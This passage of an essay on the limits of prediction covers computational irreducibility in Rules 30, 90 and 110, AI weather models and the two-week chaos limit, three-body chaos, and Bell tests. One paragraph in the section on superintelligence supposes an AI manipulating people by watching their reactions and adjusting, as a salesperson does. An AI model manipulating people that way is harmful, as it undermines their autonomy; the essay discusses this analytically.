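OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Suppose row 0 has a single black cell. In row 1, the cell to its left becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1, the centre becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and the cell to its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. In row 2 the centre becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. The table shows the first five rows of Rule 30 and of Rule 90, whose formula is left XOR right.

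| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and Rule 90 computes the same sums but keeps only whether each is odd or even. The cell x places to the right of the centre in row t is therefore black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd. For instance, the centre of row 4 is white because C(4, 2) = 6, which is even. C(t, k) is odd exactly when, in binary, t has a 1 in every position where k does, so finding a cell in row 10⁵⁰ only requires comparing two numbers of up to 167 binary digits.

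No known formula gives the value of an arbitrary Rule 30 cell from its position. Computing a cell in row n step by step takes roughly n² updates, so row 10⁵⁰ would need about 10¹⁰⁰, too many even for an earth-sized computer running since the Big Bang.

Rule 30 looks almost as simple as Rule 150, which ordinary algebra can handle completely. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives Rule 30 as p + q + r + qr, where p, q and r are the values of the left, centre and right cells, and the new cell is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Removing the term qr gives Rule 150.

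### What irreducibility means

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody could find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process takes. The word "substantially" is necessary because small shortcuts are always possible. For example, a programmer could compute the middle ten cells of every possible 30-cell block after ten steps, store the results in a table of about a billion entries, and then use the table to advance the row ten steps at a time.

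It is hard to say how much faster than simulation a method must be to count as a shortcut. For the centre column of Rule 30, Wolfram asks whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In 2011 Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a stricter definition, under which a process has no shortcut if any program that finds its nth state must in effect compute approximations of all the earlier ones. They proved that no program can find the nth state of such a process faster than simulation does, but nobody has shown that Rule 30 meets their definition.

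An irreducible process need not be undecidable. A computer with enough time and memory can find the colour of any cell in any given row of Rule 30. Undecidability arises only for questions about an unlimited future, such as whether a pattern ever appears. The two ideas are easily confused. *Coarse graining of cellular automata* (Israeli, 2006) introduces irreducible systems as ones described by "undecidable mathematical algorithms", and Wolfram has called irreducibility a sharpening of Gödel's theorem. But Gödel's theorem is about statements that a system of axioms can't settle, whereas irreducibility is about how much computation is needed for answers that a calculation is certain to reach.

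Like the digits of pi, the output of Rule 30 looks random but can be compressed into a very short program. Chaos isn't the obstacle to predicting it either, because the starting row is known exactly and there are no measurement errors to grow.

Irreducibility is therefore best thought of as a resource limit. It restricts how much the number of steps can be reduced, but not how fast a computer can run them. A computer that runs the steps faster than nature does can still predict an irreducible process in advance, and a superhuman AI with faster hardware could look further ahead than we can.

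### Rule 110

The strongest results are about Rule 110, in which a cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. In a paper published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can simulate any computer. He arranged small patterns that travel along the row so that their collisions carry out a computation.

This doesn't by itself make Rule 110 irreducible. Cook's simulation could need exponentially more steps than the computer it simulated, so enormous shortcuts could still have existed. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster simulation and proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means one can translate every problem in P, the class that ordinary algorithms solve reasonably quickly, into a question about the colour of a cell after a given number of steps. If many processors working in parallel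 could answer all such questions in a tiny fraction of the steps, they could speed up every problem in P just as much. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

Even without that belief, one can rule out the most extreme shortcuts. The time-limited diagonal argument behind Robson's theorem about checkers shows that some long computations cannot be done drastically faster. Rule 110 can carry out those computations without slowing them down too much, so no method as fast as the formula for Rule 90 can predict Rule 110 from every starting row. More modest shortcuts might still exist, and some rows are easy to predict, such as an all-white row, which stays white forever.

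### The Rule 30 prizes

Much less is known about Rule 30. Wolfram suspects that it too can simulate any computer, but it has no obvious moving patterns to build one from. Even a proof that it can would concern specially designed starting rows, and might not apply to the row with one black cell.

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column that grows from that cell:

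1. Does the column ever start repeating itself?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps?

All three were still open in September 2026. On the first, the column doesn't repeat in its first billion cells, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. One can see why by rearranging the formula to left = new XOR (centre OR right), which shows that two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both repeated, the whole pattern to their left would also repeat, and the starting row makes that impossible.

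Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column can settle on one colour if the starting row has at least one but only finitely many black cells. A column can stay white forever only if the whole row is white or every other cell to its left is black without end, and the second option requires infinitely many black cells. If a column stayed black forever, the sideways formula would make the column to its left white forever, which is impossible. Jen's work had already excluded the black case. The next simplest possibility, a column that ends up alternating between black and white, remains open.

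On the second question, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in the centre column are black, very close to half. If a fair coin toss set the colour of each cell in the starting row, every cell in later rows would also be equally likely to be black or white. This is because changing the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always changes that later cell's colour, whatever the other starting cells are. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) points out that this argument doesn't apply when the pattern starts from a single black cell, because the centre column is then one fixed sequence.

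The third question, about irreducibility, has seen the least progress. Some columns of other automata have very simple shortcuts. In the column next to the centre of Rule 150, for example, the colour in row n depends only on whether n in binary ends in an odd or even number of zeros. A machine with a few internal states could work this out by reading the digits of n. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind for Rule 30's centre column, reading the digits from last to first, would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out very small machines, but a shortcut could take many other forms.

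Wolfram has also looked for regularities in the column with statistical tests and neural networks and found none. For years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. This is reasonable evidence that there is no easy shortcut, but a well-hidden one could have escaped notice. The powers of 3 written in base 6 form a complicated pattern that another cellular automaton generates row by row, yet repeated squaring gives 3ⁿ in only about log n multiplications. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding a distant digit of pi meant computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them, although the calculation still takes at least about n steps for the nth digit.

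### Predicting less detail

Even if a process is irreducible, some facts about it may be easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and replacing each block with a single cell that records less information. They looked for cases where the simplified row follows a rule of its own, so that simplifying the row and then running the new rule gives the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying.

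Rule 146, for instance, makes a pattern that looks random. If we divide its cells into groups of three and call a group black only when all three cells are black, every three steps of Rule 146 change the groups exactly as one step of Rule 128 would. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step, so black regions shrink from both ends until they vanish. The fate of large black regions in Rule 146 is therefore easy to predict, even though its small details may be irreducible.

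Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules, but not for the other 16, which include Rule 30. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells with a faster method and found 56 new simplifications between rules, but none for those 16. Nobody knows whether larger blocks would simplify them.

The result for Rule 110 is weaker than it sounds in *Prediction* (2010), which reports that the rule "becomes relatively simple and predictable" when seen coarsely. The predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found records only whether the string 01010 appears. Rule 110 never produces that string after the starting row, so the prediction is always "no". They also constructed a better example, in which each cell has two parts, one following Rule 110 and the other Rule 128. Anyone who ignores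 the first part can easily predict the second. This proves that a process can be hard to predict in full but easy to predict in a useful part, though only for a system built to have that property.

Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room through its collisions, but engineers predict the air's pressure and temperature very well. Rule 30 also has predictable features, even though Israeli and Goldenfeld's method failed on it. About half of the cells in its centre column are black, and over the first 100,000 or so steps the boundary between the orderly left side and the random-looking part moves left by an average of about a quarter of a cell per step.

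A science of a process may be possible even when its details are irreducible. But some irreducible processes may have no simple large-scale description, and a description that does exist may leave out what people want to know. For example, someone who uses Rule 30 to encrypt a message cares about the exact cell values.

### Wolfram's argument about AI

Wolfram (2024) answers the question in his title, *Can AI Solve Science?*, with "inevitably and firmly no". He regards all natural processes as computations. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. An AI is also a computation, so it can't be systematically more sophisticated than the systems it studies, and to predict many of them it will have to go through all the steps. Wolfram calls these systems irreducible. He adds that each contains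 infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that science has always worked in these pockets.

The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the argument has a gap. Two computers can be equally sophisticated, in the sense that each can simulate the other, and still differ greatly in how many steps they need for a task. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes about n steps on any computer, while one that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets the answer almost at once. Showing that an AI can't jump ahead of a particular process requires a proof about that process, like the partial results for Rule 110.

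Wolfram also reports an experiment in which a neural network with about 800,000 parameters was trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then asked to continue new patterns for 64 steps. It predicted the simple parts well and the complicated parts only roughly. Another network had similar trouble with the paths of three bodies moving under gravity. These networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, and Wolfram warned that later innovations might change his conclusions. More importantly, a network that has to guess the answer directly is a poor model of what an AI can do. Wolfram says in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) that neither people nor language models can run code in their heads, but language models can call on software that does. An AI could also look for a shortcut by doing mathematics, as a human would.

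The remaining claim, that no AI will ever predict everything, is very plausible. It would still allow an AI to predict far more than human science can. Wolfram accepts that an AI might find pockets of reducibility that people have missed, since it can learn directly from kinds of data that our senses never encounter. More recently, in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) emphasises that human imagination decides which questions mathematics should ask. That is a view about the purpose of mathematics, and irreducibility does not support it.

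### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, conjectured that a classical learning algorithm (one that runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one) can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. His main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein could in principle fold in too many ways for any search to try them all, but AlphaFold learned from known structures to predict the shapes of most natural proteins well.

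Hassabis explained his optimism in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that natural things have been through some kind of selection, which leaves structure that an algorithm can learn. Organisms have evolved, mountains have withstood weathering, and planets have stayed in stable orbits. He contrasted these with factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn.

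Taken literally, the conjecture is probably false. Computers are physical objects, and if modern encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the encrypted messages they produce. A large quantum computer could also factor numbers that no known classical algorithm can factor efficiently. The conjecture is more plausible if it covers only systems shaped by selection, but that version is hard to test, because a defender can always say that a system the algorithm fails to predict wasn't shaped by selection in the right way.

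The five rows of Rule 30 in the table above include all eight combinations of three cells, so a learning algorithm could learn the whole rule from them. It would then have a perfect model of the rule but still no quick way to compute the value of a cell in row 10⁵⁰.

Wolfram and Hassabis disagree less about proteins than their conclusions suggest. Wolfram thinks AlphaFold-like systems have found pockets of reducibility, and that it helps that biologists mostly want a protein's general shape, not the position of every atom. He suggests testing the systems on random chains of amino acids, but concedes that this might be unfair if natural proteins share special features. Hassabis's account implies that they do, since evolution favours proteins that fold reliably. If the systems did much worse on random chains, Hassabis could take this as evidence that selection makes nature learnable, and Wolfram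 could take it as evidence that the shortcuts don't extend beyond what selection has shaped.

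## Weather forecasts and the limits set by chaos

Unlike the starting row of Rule 30, the state of the atmosphere cannot be known exactly, because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps and every instrument has some error. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess based on the time of year.

Suppose errors double every two days. After 20 days they have doubled ten times and are about 1,000 times as large as at the start. Forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy would therefore require measurements about 1,000 times as precise. In general, if errors double every D days, a forecast that starts with an error of ε stays within a tolerance of δ for

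T = D log₂(δ/ε) days.

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by the same amount, about 6.6 days in this example. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. This formula sets no absolute limit, because finer measurements would always allow longer forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of chaos in 1963 with a system of three equations. In 1969 he argued that there might be a limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted that no improvement in measurement could remove.

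### Why finer measurements might not help

Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors spread from small motions to large ones. An error about one cloud soon spoils the forecast for the thunderstorm around it, and eventually for a whole continent. Small motions change faster than large ones, so errors in them take less time to spread to the next size up.

In turbulent air, the speed of an eddy (a swirling motion) of size L is roughly proportional to L^(1/3). The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, which is proportional to L^(2/3). Suppose errors in eddies of one size spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large in about one turnover. Each halving of the size then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes a time T, a forecast with errors only in infinitely small eddies lasts for

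T + 0.63T + 0.63²T + 0.63³T + … = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

For example, if T is five days, the steps take 5, 3.1, 2, 1.25, 0.8 days and so on, for a total of 13.5 days. Perfect knowledge of all motions down to 1/32 of the largest size would allow a forecast of 12.2 days, and knowing all the smaller motions perfectly as well would add only 1.3 days.

In real air the series stops at about a millimetre, because viscosity smooths out smaller eddies. Below that size, each halving of the measurement error again adds a fixed amount of forecast time. But errors there double in about a second, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten seconds.

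The argument depends on how much energy the small motions have. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that if energy falls steeply enough as motions get smaller, small errors don't grow faster than large ones and the limit may disappear. Measurements from commercial aircraft, published in 1985, show that energy falls steeply down to scales of about 400 km and more gently below that, at a rate that makes the sum finite.

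Lorenz's model gave a limit of about two weeks, but Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that power storms outside the tropics, and that Lorenz later accepted this criticism. Lorenz's argument shows how a finite limit could arise, but estimating it requires more realistic models.

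### The two-week limit in weather models

Forecasts of large-scale weather outside the tropics are useful up to about ten days ahead, three days further than in the late 1980s. Zhang and colleagues investigated how much further ahead useful forecasts could reach. They ran the European weather centre's model many times from almost identical starting conditions, treating the model as a perfect copy of the atmosphere. Under that assumption, the differences between runs show how quickly uncertainty about the true starting conditions makes a forecast useless.

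When the starting conditions differed by as much as the uncertainty in current measurements, the runs took 10 to 12 days to become as different as randomly chosen weather states. With a tenth of that uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. A more detailed American model gave similar results, although Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it.

The errors closely followed the equation

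dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term with α describes the exponential growth of large-scale errors. β represents errors that keep arriving from small, fast motions such as those in thunderstorms. If β were zero, reducing the starting error would lengthen the forecast without limit. But if β is positive, the error grows even from a perfect start. At first it is about (β/α)(e^(αt) − 1), which reaches any given small size in a finite time. On the fitted curve, shrinking the starting error to one ten-billionth of the maximum added almost nothing to what a tenfold improvement in measurement had already gained.

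Zhang and colleagues conclude that better data could extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Halving the present errors in a forecast's starting conditions would add about two days. Smaller weather features have shorter limits, less than ten days for those under 1,000 km across and less than three days for those under 200 km.

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh criticised the study's methods, partly because real forecasting models contain errors. Sun (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answers that model error is irrelevant to a limit that assumes a perfect model. This is true by definition, but the two-week figure still depends on whether small errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors would grow faster in better models, which would make two weeks too optimistic.

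### AI models without a butterfly effect

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and by many measures forecast better than the best conventional models, but they may still misrepresent how errors grow. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather from starting conditions that differed very slightly. The differences grew only slowly, whereas in a conventional model they grow extremely fast at first, which is what Selz and Craig mean by the butterfly effect.

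*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the test on six AI models, with starting errors as small as a thousandth of today's. In a conventional model, the length of a good forecast levelled off at 12 to 13 days as the errors shrank. In some AI models it never levelled off, as if better measurements could extend forecasts forever. In others it levelled off, but only because of numerical noise in the computer's calculations. For two models, the noise vanished on a different type of processor.

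These failures make little difference to today's forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when errors in the starting conditions fall to about a tenth of their present size.

A further test covered four models that generate many possible forecasts instead of one. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that these models also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. But at a scale of about 400 km, three of the four started with as much uncertainty as a conventional model, so they had no room for growth. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, could be properly tested at that scale, and it did not reproduce the growth.

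In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple system, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on complete data showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

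Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. Its four networks advance the forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour network, tiny errors grew much as they do in a conventional model, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz's system, because the 1-hour network needs 24 times as many steps and can add errors at each one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also do not go as far as calling the growth a real butterfly effect.

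Some researchers think that AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without the errors that those motions spread. They trained a network to work out past weather from present weather, and its results were useful for 6.5 days. Conventional simulations fail when run backwards, because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow rapidly. The AI models have therefore learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, and their slow error growth is poor evidence that the weather is predictable for longer than two weeks.

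### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim have the most direct evidence against the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, to forecast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have made the forecast more accurate. Repeating this many times reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and a longer period of weather. The resulting forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the originals for 33 days.

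The changes Vonich and Hakim made to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. The version of GraphCast they used doesn't represent thunderstorms. They argue that if errors from such small motions ruined all forecasts within two weeks, no starting conditions should give this model a good forecast for a month. They suggest that small motions may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought.

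However, they chose the starting conditions after seeing the weather they were trying to predict, which a forecaster cannot do. Their changes to those conditions could make up for faults in GraphCast, or reflect the effects of thunderstorms that had not yet formed. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

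Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this further by adjusting GraphCast itself. Over ten days, changing only the starting conditions reduced its error by 79%, and changing only the model reduced it by 76%. A good fit to past weather therefore doesn't show that the new starting conditions are closer to the truth. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, changing only the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%.

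Vonich and Hakim now say these results make it less certain that their 30-day forecasts reveal a longer limit. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question. About two weeks remains the best-supported estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts, but it comes from simulations, and nobody has the measurements to test it on the real atmosphere.

### Three black holes and the Planck length

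Chaos can also magnify errors too small for any instrument to detect. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) describes simulations of 1,212 systems, each made of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. The three usually swing around each other in a complicated way until one escapes. Each simulation runs forwards to the escape and then backwards. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate calculation should return the bodies to where they started.

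At ordinary computer precision, about half of the systems failed this test. Boekholt and colleagues then made the calculations far more accurate, reaching an error setting of 10⁻⁷⁰. The fraction that failed was roughly

f = 1.4 × ε^0.029,

where ε is the error setting. The exponent is so small that each extra decimal digit of accuracy fixes only about 6% of the remaining failures.

They applied this to three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, and current theories of space probably break down at distances as short as one Planck length. Setting ε to 10⁻⁵¹ gives a failure rate of about 5%. If positions can't be more precise than a Planck length, no knower could predict what that 5% of systems will do.

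The 5% applies only to systems with no overall rotation, and the simulations used Newton's theory of gravity, not Einstein's. In smaller systems, an error doesn't have to grow by as large a factor to make the system unpredictable. According to *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), an error of one Planck length has to grow by a factor of 10³² to 10⁵¹, depending on the system's size, to become as large as the system.

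Some three-body systems are less sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes regions of starting conditions in which tiny changes don't affect the outcome. These regions lie among chaotic ones, and the pattern continued in simulations even at scales below the Planck length.

### Low ceilings on a superintelligence's skills

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos sets low limits on some skills of any superintelligence. Even one with unlimited computing power would have imperfect instruments and theories, and it could never account for every outside influence. Heat and quantum uncertainty would also add small errors that it couldn't remove. In a chaotic system, even a huge improvement in precision would let it forecast only slightly further ahead. They conclude that intelligence is much less useful where it can't improve predictions.

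In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly expects that even a very powerful AI could usually predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under gravity, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

Chaos probably limits day-to-day weather forecasts even for a superhuman AI. If Zhang and colleagues' estimate is correct, such an AI could extend today's forecasts by only about five days, and it would need much better measurements to do so. Those five days would still be very valuable, because people would have more time to prepare for floods and storms. The limit also applies only to predicting the details of the weather on a particular day.

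### Averages and steering

The statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Boekholt and colleagues found the same for three-body systems. Rough and extremely accurate calculations often gave different break-up times for a particular system, but the distributions of those times were statistically indistinguishable.

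Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems, and think a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people can. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. A superintelligence may still find some patterns in those systems.

One can also control a chaotic system without forecasting it far ahead. Suppose a quantity should stay at zero, and any deviation from zero doubles every minute. Someone who can measure it to within 0.001 can predict it to within 1 for only about ten minutes. But if they measure and correct it every minute, the deviation never exceeds 0.002. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system in a regular cycle. Controlling the weather this way would be much harder, because it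 would require tracking and correcting a vast number of unstable motions at once.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that if human behaviour is partly unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, especially to gain precise, long-term control over them. But a manipulator can watch how someone reacts and adjust, as a salesperson does, and so may need to predict only the next few minutes.

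### Brains, markets and history

It is also unclear whether human behaviour is chaotic in the relevant sense. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. They consider it unsettled whether chaos in the brain amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to affect behaviour, though they think it likely that some important aspects of behaviour are inherently unpredictable. Chaos in neurons doesn't prove that behaviour is unpredictable. The pressure in a room is predictable even though the air molecules in it collide chaotically.

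They also argue that chaos could make it much harder, or even impossible, to emulate a whole brain on an ordinary computer, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron might not be good enough. However, an emulation might only need to behave as the person plausibly might, rather than reproduce exactly what their brain would have done, much as a climate model produces realistic weather without forecasting any particular day.

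How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends on how fast small errors grow. The solar system is chaotic, but small errors in the planets' positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

The speed at which errors grow also matters for Ganguly's comparison between chaos and long chains of reasoning in language models. A reasoner can check each step and correct mistakes before they spread, as in the example of steering. Ganguly doesn't measure how fast errors grow in a language model or show that checking fails to stop them.

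Claims that markets or history are chaotic need similar evidence. Share prices are hard to predict, but this could be because unexpected news keeps arriving, rather than because small errors grow within the market. Historians can tell plausible stories in which a minor accident changed the course of a war, but they can't rerun the war without the accident to check. Some small events probably have enormous effects, while others make no lasting difference, as in the regular regions of the three-body problem. Even if history is chaotic, we can't say how far ahead a superhuman AI could predict it without estimating how fast small differences grow and whether they affect the outcome in question.

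## Bell tests and what quantum theory forbids anyone to know

Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Half of the atoms in a sample of carbon-11 decay in about 20 minutes, and an atom that has already lasted an hour is as likely to survive another 20 minutes as a new one. Physicists have found no difference between an atom that is about to decay and one that will last much longer. There might be a hidden difference that better instruments could in principle reveal, or there might be nothing more to know. Albert Einstein believed that quantum theory uses probabilities only because its description of physical systems is incomplete. Experiments have since ruled out the simplest version of this view, though not every version. The answer also matters for larger systems, because chaos can amplify atomic uncertainty.

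### The uncertainty relation

Quantum theory describes a particle by a wave function, from which one can calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. The theory implies that

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2,

where Δx is the spread (standard deviation) of the results for position, Δp is the spread for momentum, which is mass times velocity, and ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If an electron's position has a spread of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, its velocity has a spread of at least 580 kilometres per second. For a one-gram marble with the same spread in position, the minimum is so small that at that speed the marble would take about 6,000 years to cross the width of an atom.

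The uncertainty relation limits how precisely anyone can prepare particles in both position and momentum at once. Suppose physicists prepare a million electrons in the same way, then measure the position of half of them and the momentum of the other half. The spreads of the two sets of results still obey the relation. People often explain the relation by saying that measuring a particle's position disturbs its momentum. Measurements do disturb particles, but that can't explain this result, because the physicists never measure the same electron twice.

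The uncertainty relation leaves open whether each electron had an exact position and momentum all along. Quantum theory could be leaving out differences between the electrons that cause the spreads. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test ideas of this kind.

### Why predetermined answers give at most 2

Bell's test uses pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked more closely than separate descriptions of each particle can explain. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt devised the most common version, known as CHSH. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, work in distant laboratories and each receive one particle from every pair. Each randomly picks one of two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1.

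Suppose every particle carries a predetermined answer to both measurements. Call the answers of Alice's particle x₀ and x₁, and those of Bob's y₀ and y₁. Then

x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

If y₀ and y₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2.

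Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but over many pairs they can find the average of each product and combine the averages in the same way to get a number called S. If the answers are predetermined, S can't be more than 2. This assumes that neither person's choice of measurement affects the other's particle. It also assumes that their choices are unrelated to the predetermined answers, since otherwise the pairs used for each average might not be typical. Allowing some randomness in the answers doesn't raise the limit, because each particle's random results could be fixed in advance.

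Quantum theory predicts a higher value. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. For a suitably entangled pair, the average product of the two results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Let Alice's directions be 0° and 90°, and Bob's 225° and 135°. The first three products involve directions 135° apart, so each averages 1/√2. The last involves directions 45° apart and averages −1/√2, so subtracting it adds another 1/√2 to S. The total is 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest value quantum theory allows.

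### Tests without loopholes

Early Bell tests found values above 2, but sceptics could explain them in other ways. In some tests the laboratories were close enough for a signal to pass between them during a measurement. In others the detectors missed many particles, and the ones they caught might not have been typical.

*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports the first test to close both loopholes at once. The test used two electrons, each in a diamond, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart on the Delft University of Technology campus. Each electron emitted a photon, and the two photons travelled to a third laboratory between the other two, where a particular pattern of detections signalled that the electrons had become entangled. The electrons became entangled in about six of every billion attempts.

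Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the two outer laboratories. Each laboratory chose and completed its measurement within that time, so information about one laboratory's choice could not reach the other in time. The team counted every entangled pair, which removed the problem of missing particles. In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Predetermined answers would produce a violation this large at most 3.9% of the time, even if the equipment's behavior depended on earlier trials, so the result by itself is fairly weak evidence against them.

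Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023) later reported much stronger evidence in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*. They entangled two circuits 30 metres apart, ran more than a million trials in about 20 minutes, and found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033. This is closer to 2 than the Delft result but far more certain, and the probability of getting it from predetermined answers is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

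These results limit what any knower could predict. If someone could predict the result each particle would give for either measurement, those predictions would form the kind of list that the experiments rule out. This conclusion assumes that the choices of measurement are independent of the particles, that no influence passes between the laboratories faster than light, and that each measurement has only one result.

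### Whether another theory could predict better

Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argue that no theory can predict measurement results better than quantum theory does, even if the improvement falls short of certainty, such as from a 50% chance of being right to 75%. They assume that quantum theory is correct and that experimenters can choose their measurements freely, by which they mean that a choice is unrelated to anything except what it could have caused.

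The main part of their proof uses a chain of measurements. Alice and Bob share an entangled pair and always get the same result when they measure along the same direction. The chain turns this direction through 180° in 200 small steps, with successive directions assigned alternately to Alice and Bob. If some extra fact allows a prediction of +1 for Alice's first direction with a probability of 75%, it must allow a prediction of +1 for Bob's next direction with almost the same probability, because his result differs from hers only about six times in 100,000. The same is true for Alice's next direction, and so on along the chain.

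After 200 steps the direction has reversed, and +1 now means what −1 meant at the start. The fact would have to make both opposite results about 75% likely, which is impossible. With 2N steps, the extra fact can make the probabilities of the two results differ, on average, by at most

2N sin²(π/4N).

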